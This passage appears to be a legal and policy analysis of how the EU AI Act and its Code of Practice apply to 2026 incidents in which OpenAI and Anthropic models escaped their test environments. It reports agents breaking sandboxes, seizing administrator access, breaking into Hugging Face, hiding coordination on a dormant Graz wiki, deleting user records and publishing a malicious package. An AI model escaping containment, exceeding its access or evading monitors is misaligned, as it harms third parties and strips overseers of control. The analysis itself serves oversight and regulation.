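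If the Commission also accused OpenAI of breaching the Act through its research model, the judges would have to decide what "placing on the market" means for a model that no customer ever used. EU courts usually interpret exceptions narrowly and give weight to a law's purpose, which here includes protecting safety and fundamental rights. But recital 25 also commits the Act to respecting freedom of science, and a fine needs a clear basis in the Act's text, which non-binding guidelines do not provide. The Commission could probably show that the Act covers Sol, but it could easily lose over the research model.

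After such a loss, a company that found a model too dangerous to sell could keep using it in its own experiments, and the Act's strictest duties would not apply to that model. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that he did not want to ban research but that Europe needed clearer rules to discourage irresponsible corporate conduct. Legislators would probably have to write those rules for models that never reach the market.

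## Which incidents must be reported: Hugging Face, the Graz wiki and RubyGems

OpenAI's agents caused at least three incidents outside the company between May and July 2026. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the attack on Hugging Face. It also filed a report about a wiki in Graz that its agents had used as a message board, but neither OpenAI nor the Office has disclosed the filing date. By mid-September, the Office knew about the agents' activity on RubyGems, a software repository, but OpenAI had not filed a formal report about it.

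### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay", in the wording that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

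- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition requires harm that has already happened. If a model escapes from its test environment and does no damage, the company has no serious incident to report, however worrying the escape is. The list of harms also leaves out hacking, so a break-in counts only if it leads to a listed harm.

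The same definition applies to high-risk AI systems, whose providers report under Article 73. In September 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance for those reports, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). That guidance covers a different article, so it offers only limited help to a developer deciding whether to report an escaped model.

The Code of Practice is more specific. Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter sets a deadline for the first report, which depends on the type of harm:

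| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights to the outside | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

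The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Until the incident is resolved, the company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A company can therefore report early and fill in the details later.

The five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which do not appear in Article 3(49). The Commission's guidelines also treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the guidelines are not binding. A company that signed the Code has therefore promised to report a serious breach within five days, though a court might later find that the Act never required it to.

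The Code tries to make that promise easier to keep by having its signatories recognise that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The Commission takes the same position on the reporting template it published in November 2025.

### Hugging Face: reported quickly, perhaps without a duty to

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI's five-day period for reporting a cybersecurity breach began later. According to HSF Kramer (2026), OpenAI has said that it became aware of the problem only after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI's staff connected the attack to their own models on 20 July, so the deadline was 25 July. Even if the period began with the alert inside OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, the deadline was 24 July.

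OpenAI appears to have met either deadline comfortably. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally" before their incidents became public. OpenAI disclosed its incident publicly on 21 July, so it must have contacted the Commission within about a day of making the connection. The date of its formal report is not public.

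Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably does not cover it, because the attack did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or cause serious harm to property. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The definition makes that second conclusion plausible. The agents took over production servers, copied private code and collected credentials, which a regulator could call serious harm to property. If they had also reached personal data in the EU, that could point to an infringement of data protection law. But if they had broken into a server with nothing valuable on it, OpenAI's containment would have failed just as badly, and there might have been no harm to report. So whether the AI Office hears of a containment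 failure depends partly on what the agents happen to find.

A future incident could also fall outside the reporting duty if it involves only unreleased models. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that even the Hugging Face attack is probably exempt because Article 2(8) excludes testing before release. That argument works well for OpenAI's internal research model, but less well for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, described shortly before August as a released product available in Europe. Sol's small part in the attack may be the main reason OpenAI had to report any of it.

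Data protection law has a separate reporting duty, which HSF Kramer says applies equally when no human carried out the attack. But the duty to notify the authorities falls on the organisation responsible for the personal data. In the Hugging Face incident, that would normally be Hugging Face, not the developer whose agents broke in.

### The Graz wiki: a report without a clear deadline

The wiki was a dormant German-language site. Most of the press called it a German wiki, but Cornelißen identifies it as the DseWiki in Graz, Austria. OpenAI's agents occupied it for two months in the spring and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. They stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

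OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. Two days later, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from the company. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), a report by the Spanish agency EFE, and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), which draws on the Belgian agency Belga, both carried his confirmation. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, and the Commission did not name the provision under which OpenAI filed it. He added that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take.

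Reuters reported on 4 September that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. If the leadership knew by 21 August, two weeks before the Reuters report, a five-day deadline would have expired on 26 August and a 15-day deadline on 5 September. A report that arrived just before the Commission's confirmation on 7 September would have missed both.

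But neither deadline clearly applied. OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, similar to others it had already shared, and Hugging Face as a security incident. It also said neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objects in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that OpenAI had signed a standard, the Code, but concedes that the wiki does not fit any of the Code's categories well.

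Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds that the wiki incident does not obviously meet the definition in Article 3(49). Hennis suggests that OpenAI filed anyway because it had just told the public that its disclosure practices needed to expand, and a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. This is persuasive on the facts known so far. Taking over someone else's website interferes with their property, but the harm is hard to call serious when the site was dormant.

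If OpenAI reported more than it was required to, the Commission has little basis for complaining that the report was late, because Article 55 sets no deadline for incidents outside the definition.

### RubyGems: more damage, no formal report

RubyGems distributes software packages for the programming language Ruby. Its operator, Ruby Central, closed sign-ups for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files, as The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports. The public learned of OpenAI's role only on 11 September, when independent security researchers published their account. They wrote that the agents had, among other things, tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw.

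OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems but described their activity very differently. It told AFP that the agents had used the platform only to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information. It said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, and Soares likewise says the Act required a report. In the detailed remarks, the spokesperson did not say that OpenAI had broken the rules. Euractiv itself notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

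RubyGems is nevertheless a stronger case for mandatory reporting than the wiki, because a working service had to turn away new users and clean up its files. OpenAI had confirmed its agents' involvement by 12 September. If the deadlines ran from that date, it had until 17 September to report a serious cybersecurity breach, or until 27 September to report serious harm to property. When Euractiv's article appeared, OpenAI had missed the first deadline by a day but could still have met the second. Both deadlines would have been earlier if OpenAI had known of the involvement before the researchers published.

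| | Hugging Face | Graz wiki | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | July 2026 | Spring 2026 | May 2026 |
| Known effects | Servers taken over, credentials and private code taken | About 18,000 posts on a dormant site | Registrations suspended for four days, over 500 files removed |
| When OpenAI knew of its agents' role | 20 July | Weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters | By 12 September at the latest |
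| Five-day deadline, if it applied | 25 July | 26 August or earlier, if "weeks" means at least two | 17 September at the latest |
| Report to the AI Office | Yes, with first contact apparently by 21 July | Yes, at an unknown date before the Commission confirmed it on 7 September | None by 18 September |

Euractiv infers from these cases that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly and reporting only its worst incident. But its article says OpenAI did not report the Graz wiki incident, while Regnier confirmed on 7 September that it did. If Regnier was right, OpenAI reported the least damaging incident and did not report a more disruptive one, so a narrow reading of the law does not explain its choices.

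OpenAI's version of events may be a better explanation. If its agents only carried out harmless tasks on RubyGems, there was no attack to report. The researchers' version would mean that there was. OpenAI initially decides which version to act on, and it has an obvious interest in choosing the milder one.

The missing report could also expose OpenAI to a fine. The agents acted in May, before the Commission gained the power to fine, but if OpenAI learned of their role only in September, any failure to report it came after that power began. The Commission would still have to show that the incident was serious under Article 3(49). It would also have to overcome the testing exemption, which may apply because OpenAI has said it is investigating what its agents did during training. This suggests that the models involved may have been unreleased at the time.

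### How Anthropic's incidents reached the AI Office

The Commission official's remark of 31 July also covers Anthropic, so the company had told the Commission about its first three incidents before it published them on 30 July. Anthropic had found them by 24 July, so if they counted as serious cybersecurity breaches, it had to report them by 29 July at the latest. The official's remark does not establish whether Anthropic met that deadline, and it is unclear whether the company filed a formal incident report or simply told the Commission what had happened.

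How the Commission learned of the fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August and published in September, is not public.

In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. This case may fit the legal definition better than the attack on Hugging Face. If the unnamed company or its users were in the EU, the Commission could argue that the model's actions harmed property and infringed data protection rules.

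### Relying on developers to report themselves

People outside OpenAI did much to uncover all three of its incidents. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own servers, and Ruby Central was cleaning up its repository months before independent researchers traced the activity to OpenAI. Outside researchers also found the wiki posts. The Next Web concludes that a reporting system that depends on the developer noticing an incident first has an obvious weakness. On the day the Commission disclosed its talks with the two companies, its officials also said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

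Developers can also be slow to report incidents they know about. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI found that an agent had breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

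The reporting threshold is another problem. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect most incidents to go unreported under laws that require a report only after serious harm. They wrote mainly about American state laws, whose thresholds are in some respects much higher than the EU's, but their reasoning also applies to Article 3(49). A regulator needs reports to judge how dangerous an event was, so it makes little sense to wait until the danger is established before requiring one. They would make companies report the loss of control of a model even when it did no harm, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures.

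A broader duty would have covered all three OpenAI incidents, including the wiki. It would also produce many more reports, and the AI Office would need staff to read them. Arnold and Llerena propose limiting the burden by letting companies report less urgent events periodically, with several incidents combined in one report and identifying details left out.

Hennis points out that the Code already requires companies to take account of "near misses", a term that does not appear in the Act, when they identify risks and decide whether to revise their safety frameworks. But the commitment to report covers only serious incidents, so a company can record a near miss and act on it without sending the AI Office an incident report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) considers events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. It found that China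 and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework intended to speed up its reporting of misalignment, and disclosed further cases. This makes more information public, but OpenAI can change the framework at any time. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits", and argued for expanding the law so that the public would learn of the next incident whichever company caused it.

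Until legislators change the definition in Article 3(49), the AI Office can still request information about incidents that fall outside it.

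## What OpenAI and Anthropic committed to in the Code of Practice

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the EU's Code of Practice in full, so the AI Office can compare how they ran their tests with commitments they made a year earlier. Some of those commitments cover a model's development and internal use as well as its sale. The published facts suggest that both companies fell short on supervising models under test. It is less clear whether they fell short on containment, because the Code's rules on test environments are mainly meant to prevent theft of the model rather than to protect outsiders from it.

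### Who signed, and which parts

Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright help any provider of a general-purpose model show that it meets Article 53 of the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the Safety and Security chapter, which gives the few companies whose models carry systemic risk a way to meet Article 55. Bengio now sits on the Scientific Panel.

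The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

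### What signing changes legally

The Act's duties apply to Meta as much as to OpenAI. Signing the Code gives a company an accepted way to show compliance, since the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate for that purpose. Following it is still not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to the Code's statement of objectives, and a company that breaks the Code does not automatically break the law. To fine a signatory for poor security, the Commission would have to show that the company breached Article 55, and the company could reply that it had met the duty by different means.

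The European Commission says its supervision of signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. Companies that did not sign must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. The Code is therefore the usual standard of comparison for these companies too. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

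Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments in the Code into account when it sets a fine. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that signatories could expect smaller fines and less scrutiny. But Article 101 does not guarantee a smaller fine, and a company that signed the Code and then ignored it would have a weak claim to one.

A signatory can withdraw at any time. OpenAI or Anthropic would gain little by doing so now, because the Commission could still cite the commitments that applied when the break-ins happened.

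#### The first year and after

The AI Office promised to assume good faith in the first year because signatories needed time to implement the Code, including its cybersecurity measures. If a company had not fully implemented the Code, the Office would help it do so and would not necessarily treat this as a broken commitment.

The lawyer Mätzler describes supervision in that period as very cooperative, but infers from the first requests that the AI Office expects companies to have used the time to prepare, now that enforcement has begun. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it was still getting started, because its agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July 2026, a year and a day after the Code was published.

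### Development and internal use

The wording of the Safety and Security chapter supports the Commission's view that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Its signatories recognise that they should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout it, including during development before release. They promise not to continue developing, selling or using a model unless they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The glossary defines "use" to include use by the company itself.

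The glossary also helps the Commission with GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial OpenAI model that took part in the attack. Under its definitions, different versions of a model generally count as the same model, including versions with few or no safeguards. So OpenAI could not argue that its commitments applied only to the filtered version that customers use.

The Code does not settle the dispute over OpenAI's internal research model. In the chapter, "model" means a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and the AI Act's definitions take priority over the Code's. Since the Act's definition excludes models used for research before release, OpenAI could argue that it made no commitments about this one. The Commission could answer that the passages on development before release would then mean very little. That is a good argument about what the companies understood when they signed, but a voluntary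 code cannot extend the Act.

The commitments are also lighter while a model is in development. During that period, a company promises only "lighter-touch" evaluations at points it chooses itself, such as after a certain amount of training. It must complete a full risk assessment at least once before it puts the model on the market.

### How the commitments compare with the break-ins

The table below matches the main commitments to the three topics of the AI Office's requests: security, external evaluation and monitoring of use. "Possible shortfall" means the published facts point to a gap. The Commission has made no such finding.

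| Commitment | Related topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All three | Looks met: published, covers all four risks named in the Code | Covers loss of control and cyber offence; the full EU position cannot be judged |
| Risk identification and analysis | Security | Possible shortfall: warnings in May and June did not stop the tests | Possible shortfall: nobody properly checked the test machines' connections |
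| Testing without filters | External evaluation | Looks met | Looks met |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring of use | Possible shortfall: reasoning monitors did not cover these tests | Possible shortfall: nobody watched the tests as they ran |
| Security mitigations | Security | Possible shortfall: agents took over internal systems | Cannot be judged: depends on how far the Code requires isolation from the internet |
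| Independent external evaluation | External evaluation | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged |
| Model Reports | All three | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged |
| Monitoring after release | Monitoring of use | Possible shortfall for GPT-5.6 Sol | Cannot be judged without release dates |
| Clear responsibilities | None directly | Possible shortfall: warnings did not reach the right leaders | Cannot be judged |

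#### The published frameworks

Each signatory must write a safety and security framework that explains how it assesses systemic risks, what level of risk it accepts and who is responsible. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The public gets at most a summary, so the AI Office may have seen more than either company has published.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, two days after agents in one of its training runs reached the internet. The framework applies parts of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework to the Code and to California's law on frontier AI. It has risk tiers for the four risks that the Code names: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also has chapters on incident response and on who manages risk.

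Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for the same Californian law. The company's description of the framework lists cyber offence, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It does not mention harmful manipulation, which played no part in the break-ins and which Anthropic may cover in what it gives the AI Office. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* found that Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy did not comprehensively manage cyber offence, which the new framework covers.

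A signatory must reassess its framework if an incident or near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable. The reassessment must list any times the company did not follow its own rules. In July OpenAI promised to review the Hugging Face attack under its Preparedness Framework with its internal safety advisers and a committee of its board. Ten days after admitting the attack, it published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which presents cybersecurity as an example of its governance in practice but does not mention Hugging Face.

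#### Identifying and analysing risks

Companies have to assess the risks of loss of control and cyber offence for every model the chapter covers. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, and the Code's examples are mostly of models helping malicious people. The break-ins therefore fit better under loss of control, although the models needed hacking skills to carry them out.

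The Code also lists possible sources of these risks, including "colluding" with other AI models, the ability to evade human oversight, weak infrastructure security and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the law or other people's legal rights. This list closely resembles a description of the Hugging Face attack, which happened a year after it was written. OpenAI could say that it did not foresee the route its agents took, but it could not say that it had no warning about this kind of behaviour.

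Near misses also count as evidence in a risk assessment, so the behaviour OpenAI's staff had seen in May should have informed the company's assessment before it restarted tests in July. OpenAI later found that, during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly shared data without permission and probed their surroundings. The lighter-touch evaluations during development are supposed to reveal such changes. Since OpenAI identified the trend only in hindsight, its checks at the time either did not measure it or did not lead anyone to act.

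Switching off the models' filters was consistent with the Code, which requires evaluators to draw out a model's capabilities at least as well as a relevant attacker could, and to have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. Because such access is risky, the Code also requires "appropriate security measures for the evaluations". The passage refers to risks to the security of the model, so a company could argue that it does not cover harm to outsiders. It is still one of the most relevant passages in the Code for this case, because it links removing safeguards with a duty to compensate for their absence.

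Anthropic also has a problem with the quality of its tests. The Code requires evaluations to have "external validity", which a company can show by documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. Any document that described Anthropic's tests as a closed simulation was wrong.

#### Deciding whether to continue

Under the Code, OpenAI should have restarted its evaluations in July only if it had determined that the risks were acceptable. Whether anyone made that determination is not public. The AI Office can find out, because signatories must record their key risk management decisions and show it those records on request.

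Once they understood what had happened, both companies halted some of their work, but too late to prevent harm to the victims. The Code requires such a halt when a company can no longer consider the risks acceptable.

#### Safety measures and supervision

Signatories must use appropriate safety measures throughout a model's life cycle. The Code's examples include monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, and tools for keeping groups of agents safe. OpenAI already ran reasoning monitors on many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it did not run them on these evaluations.

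The Code gives monitoring only as an example, so OpenAI could argue that it had relied on isolation instead. That argument is weakened by the fact that agents had already broken the isolation in May. Anthropic could make the same argument, but it would be even weaker because the isolation Anthropic relied on did not exist.

The Code also requires clear responsibility for systemic risk at every level of a company. OpenAI seems to have had much of this structure in writing. Its *Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards, leaders who accept or reject its advice, and a board committee that oversees them. Yet OpenAI has admitted that weaknesses in passing on early warnings contributed to the incident. A company can apparently satisfy much of this commitment by formally assigning responsibilities. The Code's description of a healthy risk culture, in which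 companies act on internal reports, addresses what went wrong more directly, but it is only a list of indicators.

#### Security and test environments

The stated purpose of the security commitment is to prevent unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. It mentions "sandboxes around models", but it applies less clearly to a model that escapes from a test environment than that phrase suggests. The Code requires sandboxes in order to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights, and gives virtual machines and isolated code execution as examples. It does not expressly require the sandbox to be offline.

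A company could therefore claim to have followed the wording even though its models attacked third parties. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. Anthropic's test machines may have isolated the model's code while leaving it connected to the internet. But signatories agreed to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a sandbox that lets a model hack other companies does little for that purpose.

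The Commission's questions about containment go further than this part of the Code, since they are not limited to theft.

OpenAI's compliance is more open to challenge over the attack on its own network. Between 13 and 19 July, its agents obtained full administrator access to a cluster of research machines. The Code expressly lists AI models as possible "insider threats" and requires a security team that responds to malicious activity in a timely and effective way. The decision in June to let the tests continue after an alert counts against OpenAI here.

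#### Independent external evaluation

Before releasing a model, a signatory must normally have it evaluated by independent outsiders as well as by its own staff. The company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The outsiders need enough access, information and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and the AI Office can compare that figure with the hurried testing that Virkkunen complained about in Dublin.

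Public documents do not show whether the companies met these conditions for the models in the break-ins. The 20 days apply to evaluating a model, so the six days METR spent at OpenAI investigating an incident are not evidence of a breach. Irregular, which supplied Anthropic's tests, would count as an independent evaluator only if it did not depend on Anthropic financially or operationally.

Kelly (2026) relayed reports in September that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test either company's new models (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. In its July post on Europe, OpenAI had cited its work with the same institute as part of its support for external testing. The Code lets companies choose their evaluators, so refusing one does not break it, but the refusal makes the AI Office's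 question about who else tested the models more important.

#### Model Reports

Signatories must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they release a model, although the Office can allow a short delay. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions they would stop being acceptable. It also describes how it ran its tests and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company must also report changes that affect safeguards, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read. The Commission's October question about whether new models are harder to monitor therefore partly covers information the companies had already promised to provide.

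The duty to update these reports could be the most important part of the chapter. A company must update a report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. Examples of such grounds include near misses, so OpenAI could not avoid an update by arguing that the Hugging Face attack fell short of a "serious incident" under the Act. It could not rely on the research model's unclear status either, because Sol took part.

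OpenAI learned of Sol's involvement by 21 July and had a "reasonable amount of time" to finish updating its report. If that time ran out after 2 August without a finished update, the Commission might have the later breach it needs to impose a fine. The same applies to Anthropic, which discovered the January break-in only in August. Neither company has disclosed whether it updated its reports.

#### Monitoring after release

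This commitment fits the AI Office's third topic most closely. Signatories must gather information about a model from its release to its retirement, for example by collecting user feedback or watching software repositories and public forums. They must also give independent evaluators free access to the released model and to a version with the fewest safeguards.

Most of the Code's examples of monitoring concern customers, but its definition depends on when the company uses the model, not on who uses it. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in July, the Commission could argue that OpenAI should have been monitoring it in its own tests too. OpenAI could answer that the Code requires only "appropriate" monitoring and does not mention evaluations here.

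### Whether the Code makes enforcement easier

The best argument for the Code is that it turns the Act's four short duties into specific promises that the companies accepted in writing. For example, the Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity, while the Code lists measures and the purpose of each. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called the Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. According to AI Frontiers, no company's own framework comprehensively covered all four risks the Code names.

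Companies can reply that the Code is not law and that many of its measures require only what is "appropriate". These points limit the Code's use in court more than in an investigation, where the Commission can ask a signatory which measures it followed and what it did instead of the others. A company with no answer will struggle to show that it met the Act in some other way.

The opposing argument is that the companies themselves write the most important part of the standard they are judged by. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office is enforcing definitions that it has little power over and cannot easily compare between companies. Developers decide what counts as safe, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena says nobody makes them disclose these as decisions.

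OpenAI's governance framework defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The Act's definition contains no such figures. The publicly known damage from the Hugging Face attack was far below both of OpenAI's thresholds.

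The Preparedness Framework has a similar gap. OpenAI will not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, but it requires safeguards during development only if a model reaches the higher "Critical" level. OpenAI could therefore say that developing and testing a model below that level without safeguards was acceptable by its own criteria. The gap may matter less for its next models, the Astra class, which OpenAI wrote in August might have critical cyber capabilities.

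In a review of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also reported continuing difficulty in determining when a model has crossed a threshold, according to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy*. A threshold is hard for a regulator to enforce if even the company that wrote it cannot tell whether a model has crossed it.

The Code limits this freedom more than Martino Lena suggests. OpenAI cannot use its $1 billion figure to leave out loss of control, because every signatory must assess that risk. Companies have to justify their thresholds to the AI Office, include a safety margin and explain each decision to proceed. The Office can also reject a justification and conduct its own evaluation of the model. But the Code does not provide a common format that would let outsiders compare those choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy for that purpose.

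OpenAI's staff failed to pass on what they had seen in May, and Anthropic did not check an internet connection. The Commission can compare these failures with the Code's more concrete promises on supervision, incident response and updated reports. The thresholds the companies set for themselves don't explain either failure, so they are also not the main difficulty in this case.

Adding the missing rule on isolating dangerous tests would require revising the Code, which the AI Office plans to review at least every two years. When the Code came out, its chairs also asked for a way to make emergency updates that could take effect immediately, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. But under the Commission's procedure, companies would be invited to sign the updated text, so OpenAI and Anthropic could decline a stricter rule on testing.

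## Staff, access to models and dependence on the United States

To check what OpenAI and Anthropic report, the EU needs staff who can test their models and access to those models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026, about three months after Anthropic offered it. In between, the US government temporarily barred foreigners from using the model.

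### How ENISA got access

Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026. Because the model was so good at finding security flaws, the company gave it only to selected organisations, most of them American, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The UK AI Security Institute was among the early testers and published its results within six days of the announcement, according to Tech Policy Press.

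On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told members of the European Parliament that the EU still had no access to Mythos after talks with Anthropic, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. She said her office's analysis had found "significant capabilities" in the model, though without access the office presumably relied on other people's tests. At about the same time Anthropic declined to discuss Mythos with the Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

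On 11 May, OpenAI said it would give the AI Office access to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber (Newman and Figueiredo, *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model*, 2026). Commission spokesperson Regnier said the talks with Anthropic were "not yet at the same stage" (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic followed at the end of the month, telling the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. ENISA would be the first EU agency to get Mythos (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026).

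The two sides still had to agree on terms. *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, by Pisonero Hernández, cites a source who said the EU wanted a framework for using the model securely. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reports that one open question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. So some of the delay came from the EU's caution about giving an American company access to its systems.

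### The American export stop

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The newest were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more restricted version of the same model. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not block foreigners alone at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

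*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the background to the order. According to press reports, an American company had warned officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models' hacking abilities. The Commerce Department relied partly on a rule meant to keep technology away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but it applied the order to every country. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had earlier advised that remote use of cloud software is not one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

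The department exempted some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). But ENISA did not receive Mythos 5.1, which was already out, and it may use Mythos 5 only for defensive purposes.

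The export stop, which ZDFheute gives as the reason for the delay, explains only part of it. The order was in force for 18 days, while Anthropic and the EU argued for months about the kind and extent of access. But the American restrictions on Mythos 5 outlasted the order, and an EU official conceded to AFP that the same problem could happen again.

A second export stop could cause more trouble now that the AI Office can legally demand access to models. If the US government issued one during an evaluation, the company would have to break American law or refuse the EU access. The Commission could threaten a fine, but the company would argue that it had no lawful choice, and a fine would not give the evaluators access to the model.

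#### How much the delay mattered

At the hearing in May, Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, played down the lack of access. He said companies were already using less sophisticated models to fix flaws in their own systems, and that the new models were not "security's doomsday". This is a fair point about defending computer networks, since much of that work does not require the latest model.

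The delay is a bigger problem for supervision. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI during one of Anthropic's tests. When Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, ENISA still could not run the model to see how it behaved.

ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, and it got access to Mythos 5 by agreement. In May, Regnier said the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" access once the AI Office had its powers in August. ENISA got access less than six weeks after those powers began, so they may have strengthened the EU's position, although Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. To bring a case against Anthropic, the AI Office would probably need to run its own evaluation, because the company could object if ENISA's results were used for anything but defence.

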